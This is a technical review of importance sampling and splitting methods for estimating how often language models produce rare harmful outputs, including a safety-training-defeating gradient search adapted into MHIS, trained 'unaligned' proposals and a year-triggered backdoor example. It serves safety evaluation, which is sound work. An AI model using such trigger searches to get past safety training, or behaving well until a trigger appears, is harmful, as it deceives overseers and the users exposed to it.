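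The temperature determines how far the proposal moves from the original distribution. Take a token with probability 1% whose score is 3 higher than that of every alternative. At $T = 5$ its probability rises to 1.8%, at $T = 1$ to 17%, and at $T = 0.5$ to 80%. Triggers stay rare if the temperature is too high, but if it is too low, the proposal concentrates on a few inputs and undersamples other triggers, as in the example with the second trigger. Wu and Hilton note that, for a given score, this exponential form maximizes the average score minus $T$ times the KL divergence from the original distribution. The optimal policy under a KL penalty has the same formula, with $\beta$ in place of $T$.

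### MHIS: a walk through whole inputs

ITGIS reweights each position separately, so it cannot represent dependence between positions. Suppose the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same. ITGIS can make matches common only by favoring the same few tokens in both positions, and it then undersamples all the other matching pairs.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input by the target logit itself:

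$$g(x) = \frac{p(x)\,\exp(M_t(x)/T)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\exp(M_t(x)/T)\right].$$

Drawing from this distribution directly would require a sum over all inputs. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm instead uses a random walk that, in the long run, visits each input with frequency proportional to $g(x)$. Each step goes as follows.

1. Pick a random position in the current input $x$ and compute the gradient of the target logit there.
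2. Draw a replacement token with probability proportional to its original probability times $\exp(\text{gradient}/T)$. Call the changed input $x'$.
3. Compute $r = \dfrac{g(x')\,\phi(x \mid x')}{g(x)\,\phi(x' \mid x)}$, where $\phi(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of suggesting $x'$ from $x$.
4. Move to $x'$ with probability $\min(1, r)$, and otherwise stay at $x$.

The unknown $Z$ cancels in the ratio. The $\phi$ terms correct for the bias that the gradient introduces in step 2. Without the gradient, $r$ would be $\exp((M_t(x') - M_t(x))/T)$, so the walk would accept every change that raises the logit and 37% of those that lower it by $T$. The gradient makes useful suggestions more frequent. Wu and Hilton adapted this step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that searches for prompts that defeat a model's safety training.

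The importance weight is $p(x)/g(x) = Z\exp(-M_t(x)/T)$, so $Z$ is still needed at the end. MHIS estimates it from the inputs that the walk has already visited. Averaging $\exp(-M_t(x)/T)$ over $g$ cancels the exponential in $g$ and leaves $\sum_x p(x)/Z = 1/Z$. Substituting the sample average gives

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_{j:\,x_j \in A} \exp(-M_t(x_j)/T)}{\sum_{j} \exp(-M_t(x_j)/T)}.$$

(The paper's pseudocode inverts this weight, but its definitions lead to the version here.) The estimate is no longer exactly unbiased, because it is a ratio of two sample averages and the walk only approximates $g$. A lower temperature isn't always better, because the walk has to visit enough ordinary inputs to estimate $Z$. If every recorded input were a trigger, the formula would give an estimate of 1, however rare the event. Wu and Hilton report that the method of estimating $Z$ made little difference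 in practice, and that most of the error came from other steps.

### The test

The three transformers are tiny by current standards, with one, two and four layers, and were trained on web text and Python code. The eight input distributions produce sequences of 21 to 34 tokens, with each token drawn independently. They include hexadecimal strings, random English words, random Spanish tokens, Python tokens ending with a colon, and capital letters after "He screamed:" or "She screamed:". Wu and Hilton developed the methods on four of the distributions and held out the other four for a final test, which gave qualitatively the same results.

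For nearly every model and distribution, the experiments used 256 target tokens, chosen at random from those with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ according to the reference run of $2^{32}$ inputs. Each method had roughly $2^{16}$ model calls per token, except that MHIS used 1.5 times as many because it discarded the first third of each walk. The temperatures were chosen by trying nine values between 0.2 and 5 on 100 tokens with higher probabilities, from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$. This is sensible because direct sampling can measure probabilities of that size with a moderate amount of compute.

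To score an estimate $\hat\mu$ against the true probability $\mu$, they used the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$D(\mu, \hat\mu) = \frac{\mu}{\hat\mu} - \ln\frac{\mu}{\hat\mu} - 1.$$

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio between the estimate and the true value, so an error by a factor of ten in a given direction gives the same loss at $10^{-9}$ as at $10^{-5}$. It penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, which suits a safety argument because underestimates do more damage there. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. At a factor of a hundred, the losses are 3.6 and 94. The loss is also a proper scoring rule, so someone unsure of the true value minimizes their expected loss by reporting its average under their beliefs.

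However, the methods often returned an estimate of zero, which has infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton passed every estimate through a curve $\hat\mu \mapsto a\hat\mu^c + b$ before scoring it. They fitted $a$, $b$ and $c$ to the true probabilities, separately for each method and distribution on each model, leaving out the token being scored. The table gives the resulting losses, averaged over the eight distributions. The best constant is a single number used as the estimate for every token. It stands in for direct sampling, which would return zero almost every time.

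| Model | Best constant | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Both methods also had lower average losses than the two activation-based methods in the same paper.

These losses are hard to interpret directly, but the paper's second measure, squared error in the natural logarithm of the probability, is easier. On the 4-layer model it averages 6.98 for the constant, 4.04 for ITGIS and 2.81 for MHIS. Taking the square root and exponentiating gives typical errors of a factor of about 14, 7.5 and 5.3. MHIS therefore contains information about which tokens are rarer than others, but its estimates are typically wrong by a factor of about five even after calibration against the true probabilities.

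### Why MHIS does better on larger models

MHIS outperforms ITGIS on the 4-layer model mostly because the loss of ITGIS rises with every increase in model size, while the loss of MHIS stays roughly level. Wu and Hilton believe that larger models are harder to approximate as linear functions and depend more on interactions between tokens. ITGIS averages gradients over many inputs, so effects that are positive in some contexts and negative in others cancel out. MHIS computes a fresh gradient for the current input and then checks the actual change in the logit.

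One of the distributions fits this explanation well. Its inputs pair letters with words, as in "A for American R for Return", and end with a letter that still needs a word. On the 1-layer model, ITGIS had a loss of 0.80 and MHIS 1.23. On the 4-layer model, ITGIS rose to 2.30, close to the constant's 2.50, while MHIS fell to 0.55, its lowest loss in any setting. The larger model plausibly finds an earlier occurrence of the final letter and copies the word that followed it. A word would then make the target output more likely only if it were next to the right letter, and ITGIS's average over inputs would hide that dependence.

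The pattern is not uniform, since ITGIS still did better than MHIS on the 4-layer model for random English and Spanish tokens. Three small models also give little basis for extrapolating a trend.

### How the methods do without calibration

The fitted curve is a serious weakness of the comparison. Fitting it requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real application. It also hides failures by turning an estimate of zero into $b$, a number chosen to suit the test tokens. When Parulekar and Liu reran both methods with the same temperatures but no curve, the estimates for the rarest tokens were often zero. Using a loss that stays finite at zero, they found that both methods did worse on average than the better of the two activation methods on all three models, reversing the original order. The size of the gap depends on how heavily the loss penalizes an estimate of zero,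 though any reasonable loss would treat zero as a bad estimate.

The test therefore covers events down to $10^{-9}$, but it doesn't show that either method can reliably estimate probabilities that small.

Both methods also need a new search for every target token, which Parulekar and Liu measured at about one to two minutes per token on the 2-layer model. Estimating the probability of all 48,262 tokens with ITGIS would take about 3.2 billion model calls, compared with 4.3 billion for the brute-force run, which covers the whole vocabulary at once. The methods therefore save a lot of computation only when estimates are needed for a few particular tokens.

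### What limits the setting

The input distributions are artificial, and even the English one produces random words rather than sentences. ITGIS requires independent tokens. MHIS could in principle work with other distributions, but it needs the probability of each input, and nobody knows the probability of a real user's prompt. Wu and Hilton suggest defining the input distribution as the output of a separate generative model, which would supply these probabilities. The estimates would hold only to the extent that the model's outputs resemble real users' prompts.

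The events are also artificial. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the research took place, concedes that a developer worried about a specific token could block it with a filter. The harms people worry about involve long outputs or a series of actions. The models also decode at temperature 0, which is deterministic, so the results do not provide the output-side probability that the KL argument needs.

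Importance sampling also has to find an input that triggers the rare output. ARC gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. The hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that finding an input with a given 256-bit output is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero. But treating the output as random immediately gives an estimate of $2^{-256}$. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a case closer to the safety concern, a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. If the target logit hardly changes until the trigger is complete, its gradient can't guide the search. Hilton concludes that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising for such cases.

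For the same reason, these methods add little to existing ways of reducing rare harm. A developer who trained a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate would be searching for triggers and training on them, which is ordinary adversarial training.

### What followed

Some later work in the same setting tries to reduce computation or improve reliability. Cao, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, introduced Delayed-Acceptance MHIS, which screens each proposed change with a fast approximation and runs the full calculation only on changes that pass. A correction in the second stage preserves the walk's long-run distribution. Yang and colleagues cite this work as an improvement in computational efficiency. Faster steps allow a longer walk with the same compute, but the walk must still reach a trigger. Parulekar and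 Liu searched the model's activations instead of text.

Other researchers sample outputs instead of inputs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* studies whole completions of a fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to such completions, and on most harmful requests their estimates from 1,000 samples agreed with those from direct sampling of 10,000. The forum post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* describes longer outputs on natural prompts as closer to realistic safety evaluations than single tokens on formally specified inputs. When the prompt is fixed, the proposal must be a distribution over outputs, which researchers usually get by altering the model.

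## Importance sampling with an altered model

For a fixed prompt, a natural proposal is a version of the language model altered to produce the event more often. The altered model still writes one token at a time and assigns an exact probability to every text, so the correction for sampling from it instead of the original is also exact. The result is an output-side probability, the kind the KL argument requires.

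### Weights for whole outputs

Let $g$ be the altered model. The estimator draws $N$ outputs from $g$ for the prompt $x$, has the judge mark each one, and computes

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(y_i)\,\mathbf{1}[y_i \in E], \qquad w(y) = \frac{p(y\mid x)}{g(y\mid x)} = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{p(y_\ell\mid x,y_{<\ell})}{g(y_\ell\mid x,y_{<\ell})}.$$

An output's weight is the product of its per-token probability ratios, with the reference model's probability divided by the altered model's. Suppose a harmful reply has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.2 under the reference model and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.25 under the altered model. The ratios are 0.0025, 0.83 and 0.8, and their product is 1/600. The altered model writes this reply 600 times as often as the reference model does, so each occurrence counts as 1/600 of a hit. Computing the weight takes little more than one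 pass of the finished text through the reference model. On GPT-2 Small, Yang and colleagues found that each sample took only 10% more compute than direct sampling.

Because the ratios multiply, small differences between the models compound over a long output. If the log ratio varied independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight would typically vary by a factor of about 2 over 50 tokens, 9 over 500 tokens and 1,200 over 5,000. A few samples with very large weights can then dominate the average.

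### Scarcity and dispersion

Two properties of the altered model determine the error. Let $r$ be the probability of the event under $g$, and let $p_E$ and $g_E$ be the two models' distributions over harmful outputs only. The weight of a harmful output equals $p/r$ times $p_E(y)/g_E(y)$. The factor $p/r$ is the same for every harmful output, so the weights vary only as much as the two models disagree about which harmful outputs are more likely. Working out the variance from this gives the decomposition of Yang and colleagues:

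$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2(p_E\,\|\,g_E)}{r}\right], \qquad \chi^2(p_E\,\|\,g_E) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim g_E}\left[\left(\frac{p_E(y)}{g_E(y)}-1\right)^2\right].$$

The term $(1-r)/r$ is the relative variance per sample that direct sampling would give for an event of probability $r$. It shrinks as the altered model produces harmful outputs more often. The term with $\chi^2$ measures how much the weights vary across harmful outputs. It is zero if the altered model has raised the probability of every harmful output by the same factor.

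A change that improves one term can make the other much worse. Suppose a model produces a certain harm once in a billion outputs, and 20% of these harmful outputs are direct answers while 80% are stories. The table compares direct sampling with three altered models. Each altered model preserves the relative probabilities among direct answers and among stories.

| Sampling from | Event frequency $r$ | Direct answers / stories | Scarcity | Dispersion | Samples for 10% error |
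|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | $10^{-9}$ | 20% / 80% | $10^9$ | 0 | $10^{11}$ |
| Altered model, even | 10% | 20% / 80% | 9 | 0 | 900 |
| Altered model, slightly uneven | 10% | 50% / 50% | 9 | 3.6 | 1,260 |
| Altered model, lopsided | 90% | 99.999% / 0.001% | 0.1 | 71,000 | 7.1 million |

The lopsided model produces the event nine times as often as the even one but needs about 8,000 times as many samples. Someone who ran it would probably not notice the problem. A run of 1,000 samples has a 99% chance of containing no harmful story. The estimate is then about $2\times10^{-10}$, which is five times too low, and its apparent standard error is only about 1%, because the roughly 900 harmful samples all have the same weight. In the other 1% of runs, a harmful story appears and the estimate is about ninety times too high.

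A common check on the weights is the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would carry as much information. As a fraction of the $n$ harmful samples it is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

As the number of samples grows, this ratio tends to $1/(1+\chi^2)$, which is about one in 64,000 for the lopsided model. In a typical run of 1,000 samples, however, it equals 1, its maximum. A low effective sample size is a reliable sign of a problem, but a high one reflects only the outputs sampled in that run.

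### How many samples are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a rule for the number of samples that does not go through the variance. To estimate the probability of a rare event to within a small relative error, one needs roughly

$$n \approx \exp\big(\mathrm{KL}(p_E\,\|\,g)\big)$$

samples. The divergence here is an average over the harmful outputs that the reference model would produce, so it grows when the altered model neglects any of them. In direct sampling, $g$ is the reference model itself. Each harmful output is then $1/p$ times as probable under $p_E$ as under $g$, the divergence is $\ln(1/p)$, and the rule gives $n \approx 1/p$.

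Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, use an identity that splits this divergence much as the variance splits:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_E\,\|\,g) = \ln\frac{1}{r} + \mathrm{KL}(p_E\,\|\,g_E).$$

The required sample size is therefore about $1/r$, the number of draws per hit, multiplied by a penalty for mismatch within the event.

The rule assumes that the logarithm of $p_E(y)/g(y)$ stays fairly close to its average over harmful outputs. This assumption fails in the lopsided example, where the ratio is about 0.2 for direct answers and 89,000 for stories. The rule gives about 6,700 samples, but that many samples would still have a 94% chance of containing no story. Beh and colleagues prove an exact condition that covers such cases: $n$ must be large compared with the ratio $p_E(y)/g(y)$ for nearly all harmful outputs that the reference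 model would produce. Here that means well over 89,000 samples. They also prove that a growing number of hits does not guarantee a good estimate. In the example, the 6,700 samples would contain about 6,000 hits but probably no stories.

Nobody can check these conditions directly for a language model, because they depend on harmful outputs that nobody has seen. The usual substitute is to estimate the variance from the samples and stop sampling when the estimate is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this test is unsound. For any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the estimated variance will very probably have fallen below the tolerance, and that size depends only on the tolerance, not on how badly the two distributions match. They suggest monitoring the largest weight's share of the total weight instead, but they also give a counterexample to this test, in which about half of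 the target distribution's probability is on a single point that the proposal distribution rarely produces.

Rarity is less of an obstacle to importance sampling than a poor match between the proposal and $p_E$. Beh and colleagues analyze the event that a Gaussian variable exceeds a threshold in one direction, using the Gaussian closest to $p_E$ as the proposal. As the threshold rises and the event becomes arbitrarily rare, the divergence between the two distributions approaches about 0.42 nats, so the sample size needed for a reliable estimate hardly grows. But if the proposal's direction is wrong by any fixed angle, the divergence grows without limit. Whether importance sampling works for language models therefore depends on how closely an altered model can match the reference model's distribution of harmful outputs.

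### Steered proposals

Angell and colleagues alter the model by activation steering, which shifts its internal activations by an adjustable amount along a direction associated with a behavior. Stronger steering makes harmful outputs more common but moves the altered model further from the reference model. They use two methods to limit this mismatch.

One option is to mix the two models at every token, giving the reference model's distribution weight $\alpha$ and the steered model's weight $1-\alpha$. Each per-token ratio is then at most $1/\alpha$, and every output that the reference model can produce stays possible. But the resulting cap on the importance weight of a whole output is very loose. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and 100 tokens, it is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Another option is to draw a fraction $\alpha$ of whole outputs from the reference model and the rest from the steered model,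 and compute the importance weights from the combined distribution. This would cap each weight at $1/\alpha$, so the variance would be at most about $1/\alpha$ times that of direct sampling.

The other technique is to have the steered model write the opening tokens and the reference model write the rest. Every ratio after the switch equals 1, so only the opening tokens affect the reply's weight, however long the reply is. This works to the extent that the opening determines whether the reply will be harmful.

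The steering strength, the mixing weight and the switching point define a family of proposals. To choose among them, Angell and colleagues minimize $\mathrm{KL}(p_E\,\|\,g)$, the same divergence that appears in the sample-size rule. They cannot sample from $p_E$, so they draw outputs under randomly chosen settings, reweight the harmful ones to match the reference model's distribution, and select the setting that gives those outputs the highest weighted average log-probability. This is a version of the cross-entropy method, a standard technique in rare-event simulation. It can score any setting without drawing new outputs, but the choice reflects only the kinds of harm that the random settings produced. They choose one proposal per model using 10% of the requests and apply it to all of them.

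The tests used the 313 StrongREJECT requests and five safety-tuned models already described, without attempts to circumvent the models' safeguards. The gap between one deterministic answer and 10,000 random ones appeared in all five models.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, deterministic decoding | Requests with at least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
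| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples the order reversed.

For each request, Angell and colleagues then compared an estimate from 1,000 samples of the chosen proposal with the fraction of harmful answers among 10,000 direct samples. Most of the estimates agreed with the direct ones. They report that importance sampling matched the direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough for probabilities of about $10^{-4}$. At that probability, 500 direct samples would have only a 5% chance of containing any harmful answers. On all five models, the chosen proposal also had a lower error than proposals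 with other steering strengths.

They repeated the comparison on two of the models for flattery and made-up facts, two faults that can appear in answers to harmless questions, using 20 leading questions for each fault. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two. A response counted only if the judge also found it coherent, so nonsense produced by steering the model did not count.

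These comparisons provide little evidence about probabilities below $10^{-4}$. A reference value of $10^{-4}$ comes from one harmful answer in 10,000, which is compatible at 95% confidence with a true probability anywhere from about $2.5\times10^{-6}$ to $5.6\times10^{-4}$. The comparisons also exclude every request whose reference value was zero. Based on the repeated-sampling results, this excludes about 73% of the requests for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B, the two models for which harm is rarest and an efficient estimator would be most useful. It also biases the remaining reference values upward. A request with a true probability of $10^{-5}$ has about a 10% chance of producing one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, and when it does, its reference value is ten times too high.

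Yet the paper reports estimates far below this range, including $1.4\times10^{-7}$ for Llama-3.1-8B and the $5\times10^{-12}$ for Phi-4 mentioned earlier. For 1,000 samples to average $5\times10^{-12}$, the weights of the harmful ones must add up to only $5\times10^{-9}$, so every harmful answer was one that Phi-4 would almost never write. The weights alone cannot show whether harm really is this rare for the request, or whether the steered model wrote other harmful answers and missed the kind that Phi-4 occasionally writes. For Qwen2.5-7B, the paper reports an estimate of exactly zero for the same request, which is surely too low for a model that samples from its full output distribution.

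The method needs access to the model's internals and has so far been tried only on single replies by models that do not reason at length before answering. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend it to reasoning models and to conversations. In both cases, the weight covers every token the altered model writes, including hidden reasoning, so the spread of the weights is likely to be a much bigger problem.

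### Training a proposal

Angell and colleagues need examples of the behavior to find the steering direction, and some harmful samples to choose the settings. For an event at $10^{-9}$, such samples may not exist. Yang and colleagues avoid this requirement by training the proposal. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, adds a small set of trainable adjustments to the model's weights. At each step it draws a batch of $B$ outputs from the current altered model and changes the adjustments so as to increase

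$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[S(y_i) - \lambda\,R(y_i)\big].$$

During training, the judge is replaced by a surrogate $S$, a score that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. The judge's verdict would be useless at first because it is "no" for practically every output. If the event is that a certain token appears, the surrogate is the average log-probability that the altered model gives to that token at each position. This average varies between outputs even if the token never appears. The surrogate need not match the event exactly. If it also gives high scores to some harmless outputs, the proposal wastes samples on them. If it scores some harmful outputs low, the proposal may give them too little probability, which makes their weights very large.

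The penalty $R$ adds up, over all positions, the KL divergence of the altered model's next-token distribution from the reference model's. Its average over the altered model's outputs is $\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p)$, the quantity that a KL budget limits. The variance formula instead uses $\chi^2$, and the sample-size rule uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction. Yang and colleagues chose $\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p)$ because it can be estimated from a batch of samples. Outputs that the altered model rarely draws contribute most to $\chi^2$, so an estimate of $\chi^2$ from a batch is least reliable when coverage is worst. But $\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p)$ can be small even when coverage is poor. In the lopsided example, $\chi^2$ is about 64,000, while $\mathrm{KL}(g_E\,\|\,p_E)$ is only 1.6 nats. The penalty helps keep the proposal from concentrating on a few outputs, but it cannot restore a kind of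 output that the surrogate misses, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

The right strength $\lambda$ depends on the event and changes during training. If it is too low, the proposal collapses onto a few outputs, and if it is too high, the event stays rare. The method therefore raises $\lambda$ when the effective sample size falls below a target and lowers it when the size rises above it. It computes the effective sample size from the weights of the whole batch until a tenth of the outputs fall in the event, and after that from the weights of only the outputs in the event. After training, the method keeps the altered model fixed and computes the estimate from fresh samples drawn from it. For single-token events, training took 300 steps of 128 samples, or 38,400 samples.

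### Reference values for events near one in a billion

The tests covered 319 combinations of event, model and output length, on GPT-2 Small and an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, each with one fixed prompt that starts or requests a story. In 246 of them, the event is that one chosen token appears. Yang and colleagues chose such events because they can compute accurate reference values from next-token probabilities, without counting hits. The method works because any output that contains token $v$ contains it for the first time at exactly one position, so the probability of the event is the sum over positions of the probability that $v$ first appears there. For an ordinary output $y$ from the reference model, the quantity

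$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p(v\mid x,y_{<\ell})\,\mathbf{1}[v\notin y_{<\ell}]$$

therefore has the event's probability as its average. The same outputs serve for every token in the vocabulary. The standard error was 0.7% for the rarest token in 50-token outputs of GPT-2, at $4.0\times10^{-9}$, and 1.3% for the rarest in 10-token outputs of Gemma, at $1.1\times10^{-9}$. The importance-sampling estimates did not use this shortcut. They relied on a plain yes-or-no test, as they would have to for other events.

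To measure accuracy, Yang and colleagues use the quantile log error,

$$E_{0.95} = Q_{0.95}\left(\left|\log_{10}\frac{\hat p}{p}\right|\right),$$

where $Q_{0.95}$ is the 95th percentile over repeated estimates. A value of 1 means that 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the true probability, in either direction. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error. They prefer this to the mean squared relative error, in which an underestimate can never cost more than 1, while an estimate ten times too high costs 81. By that measure, the token with the worst estimates in one of their tests, consistently too low, showed the greatest improvement over direct sampling. The quantile log error has a blind spot of its own, since it ignores how wrong the worst 5% of estimates are. The repeated estimates for each event also came from a single trained proposal, so they do not show how much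 the result would change if someone trained it again.

For the 60 GPT-2 token events between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, the quantile log error averaged 1.17 with 128 samples per estimate, so about 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 15 of the true probability. An error of that size barely affects a KL bound with a budget of one nat, but it throws off a cap on probability ratios by the same factor. The errors were larger on Gemma, which has a vocabulary five times the size of GPT-2's.

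These are the rarest outputs for which anyone has checked an output-side importance-sampling estimate against a reliable value, and the method greatly reduces the number of samples needed. The next table gives the number needed for a quantile log error of 1 on GPT-2 Small. The first row is an average over ten events, and each of the other rows is for a single event in 10-token outputs.

| Event | Probability | Direct samples | Samples from trained proposal | Gain in samples | Gain including training |
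|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, in 50-token outputs | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 92 million | 1,103 | 84,000 | 949 |
| Three tokens in a set order | $1.3\times10^{-6}$ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 2,090 | 35 |
| Three tokens in a set order | $5.8\times10^{-6}$ | 521,000 | 512 | 1,020 | 7.6 |
| Three tokens in any order | $3.7\times10^{-6}$ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 196 | 11 |
| Three tokens in any order | $8.1\times10^{-5}$ | 37,000 | 640 | 58 | 0.6 |

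The accuracy target is modest. Direct sampling meets it with enough samples to expect about three hits, when the chance of seeing none falls to 5%. Even so, direct sampling would take more than three weeks of processor time for a typical event in the first row, whereas the trained proposal took about 37 minutes, roughly half of it for training.

The gains are much smaller for three tokens in any order. Using a trained proposal reduced the total compute, including training, for only the rarest of the five such events. This is partly because these events are less rare, so there was less to gain. But the any-order event with a probability of about $4\times10^{-6}$ needed eight times as many samples as an ordered event of similar rarity. The proposal has to cover all six orders of the tokens in roughly the right proportions, and real harms can come about in far more than six ways.

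Another 63 tests come closer to judged harm. In these, the event is that a simple profanity classifier's score, summed over tokens, exceeds a threshold. The proposals again saved many samples. On GPT-2, for instance, 64 samples gave an estimate about as accurate as 35,000 direct samples would. But the first-appearance method does not work for this event, so Yang and colleagues had to count hits in 512,000 direct samples. The rarest such event has a probability of about $6\times10^{-5}$, with a standard error of 18%. Neither paper, then, checks an estimate much below $10^{-4}$ for events defined by a classifier or judge.

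### Finding a surrogate for real harm

In all these tests, the surrogate follows almost directly from the definition of the event. Nobody has a comparable score for "an agent obtains elevated permissions and deletes important data". Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding a necessary condition, such as the delete command, and letting the judge reject outputs that lack the rest of the event. They tried a small version of this idea by training a proposal to produce one token and then using it for related events. The error grew both when the event required additional tokens and when it accepted alternative tokens. They describe these results as preliminary.

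Yang and colleagues also trained two less flexible proposals with the same objective. One adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, and the other adds a fixed vector to its output scores. On 50-token outputs, both had larger errors than the full method and lost more of their advantage as the accuracy target tightened. The activation version resembles steering, which suggests that steered proposals may do poorly on long outputs. However, Yang and colleagues did not test Angell and colleagues' method, because that method needs examples of the event to start from.

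The trained proposals are also relevant to the KL argument, apart from their use in estimation. Each is a policy optimized under a KL penalty, with a stand-in for the event as its reward. In one case, training raised the frequency of an event from $1.4\times10^{-8}$ to 26% of outputs, which requires a divergence of at least 4.2 nats. Training took 38,400 samples, whereas the reference model would produce the event about once in 69 million. In the worst case under the KL bound, a policy uses its allowed divergence to make the rare event more likely. This result shows that ordinary gradient training can find such policies when the reward favors the event.

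## Splitting and resampling during generation

Splitting reaches a rare event in stages. It keeps a population of samples, copies those that have moved towards the event, drops others, and tracks how much probability the remaining samples represent. The samples can be prompts, complete responses or partial ones. Splitting can leave the reference model unchanged, but it needs some signal of which samples are getting closer to the event.

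### One small probability as a product of larger ones

Suppose a score $s(y)$ measures how close an output is to the event, and the event is a score of at least $\tau$. Choose levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = \tau$, with $L_0 = -\infty$. An output above one level is also above every lower one, so

$$\Pr(s \ge \tau) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}).$$

If a tenth of all outputs pass the first level, a tenth of those pass the second, and so on, six levels give a probability of $10^{-6}$. Each factor of 1/10 is easy to estimate. With 1,000 independent samples per level, each estimate has a relative variance of 0.009. The six variances add up to 0.054, so the estimate of the full probability has a relative standard error of 23% with 6,000 samples in total. Direct sampling would need about 18.5 million samples to reach the same error.

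The advantage of splitting over direct sampling grows as the event becomes rarer. Under the same assumptions, splitting requires about $900K^2$ samples for an error of 10%, which is 32,400 samples at a probability of $10^{-6}$ and 72,900 at $10^{-9}$. Direct sampling requires $10^8$ and $10^{11}$ samples, respectively.

The hard part is obtaining samples above a level that only one output in 100,000 passes. Adaptive multilevel splitting generates them from the samples it already has. Parulekar and Liu describe the general procedure and apply it to a model's internal activations. With a factor of 1/10 per level, the procedure works as follows.

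1. Draw $N$ samples from the original distribution and score them.
2. Set the next level at the score that the top tenth of the samples reach.
3. Discard the samples below the level, and copy the survivors until there are $N$ again.
4. Change each copy with a random walk whose long-run distribution is the original one restricted to scores above the level. The walk refuses any move that would fall below it.
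5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches $\tau$, then multiply the fractions.

This method doesn't require knowing the right levels in advance. Suppose a run with 1,000 samples gives an estimated probability of $10^{-5}$ for passing all five levels, and 130 of the final 1,000 samples are in the event. The estimated probability of the event is then $10^{-5} \times 0.13 = 1.3\times10^{-6}$.

Most of the risk is in step 4. A copy that stays identical to its parent adds no information. If the walk moves slowly, a thousand samples may all descend from a handful of ancestors, and they will miss any kind of harmful output those ancestors don't lead to. The 23% error above was calculated for independent samples, so it doesn't include the error this causes. The score also has to rise gradually. If the score is only the judge's yes or no, almost every sample in the first round scores zero, and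 there is no top tenth to keep.

### Splitting over prompts

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) applies this scheme to prompts. Its method, RARETRAP, only sends prompts and reads responses, so it also works on proprietary models. The target model decodes deterministically, so the result is a probability over prompts.

Splitting over prompts requires a known prompt distribution and a way to make small changes to a prompt. RARETRAP gets both from a vector of Gaussian random numbers. A fixed random map turns the vector into one point for each position in the prompt. The points lie in the embedding space of a separate open model, and each position is filled with the token whose embedding is nearest to its point. Each step of the random walk shifts every coordinate of the vector a little, sends the new prompt to the target model, and keeps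 the change if the response still passes the current level.

The events are very long answers and degenerate repetition, which are wasteful rather than dangerous. Length is an ideal score for splitting because the levels can rise from a few hundred tokens to many thousands. Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, and also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for length. They report inducing severe behavior and computing its probability with as few as 200 evaluations. That is too few to measure very rare events well. For example, four rounds of 50 prompts, each keeping the top tenth, would reach a probability of $10^{-4}$, but with a relative error of at least 85%.

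The estimates varied substantially with both the prompt distribution and the target model. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer them as controlled measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in deployment. RARETRAP defines the prompt distribution explicitly, which solves one problem with importance sampling over inputs. But the map doesn't require the chosen tokens to form a sentence, so the prompts may have little in common with anything a user would write.

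### Look-ahead functions

Splitting can also happen while the model writes, which gives an output-side probability. The ideal score for a partial response is the probability that the reference model, continuing from that point, ends up in the event:

$$\psi^*(y_{\le\ell}) = \Pr(E \mid x, y_{\le\ell}).$$

Yang and colleagues point out that computing the score $\psi^*$ directly is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible continuation. For an empty response, $\psi^*$ equals the event's probability $p$, so anyone who could compute it would not need an estimator.

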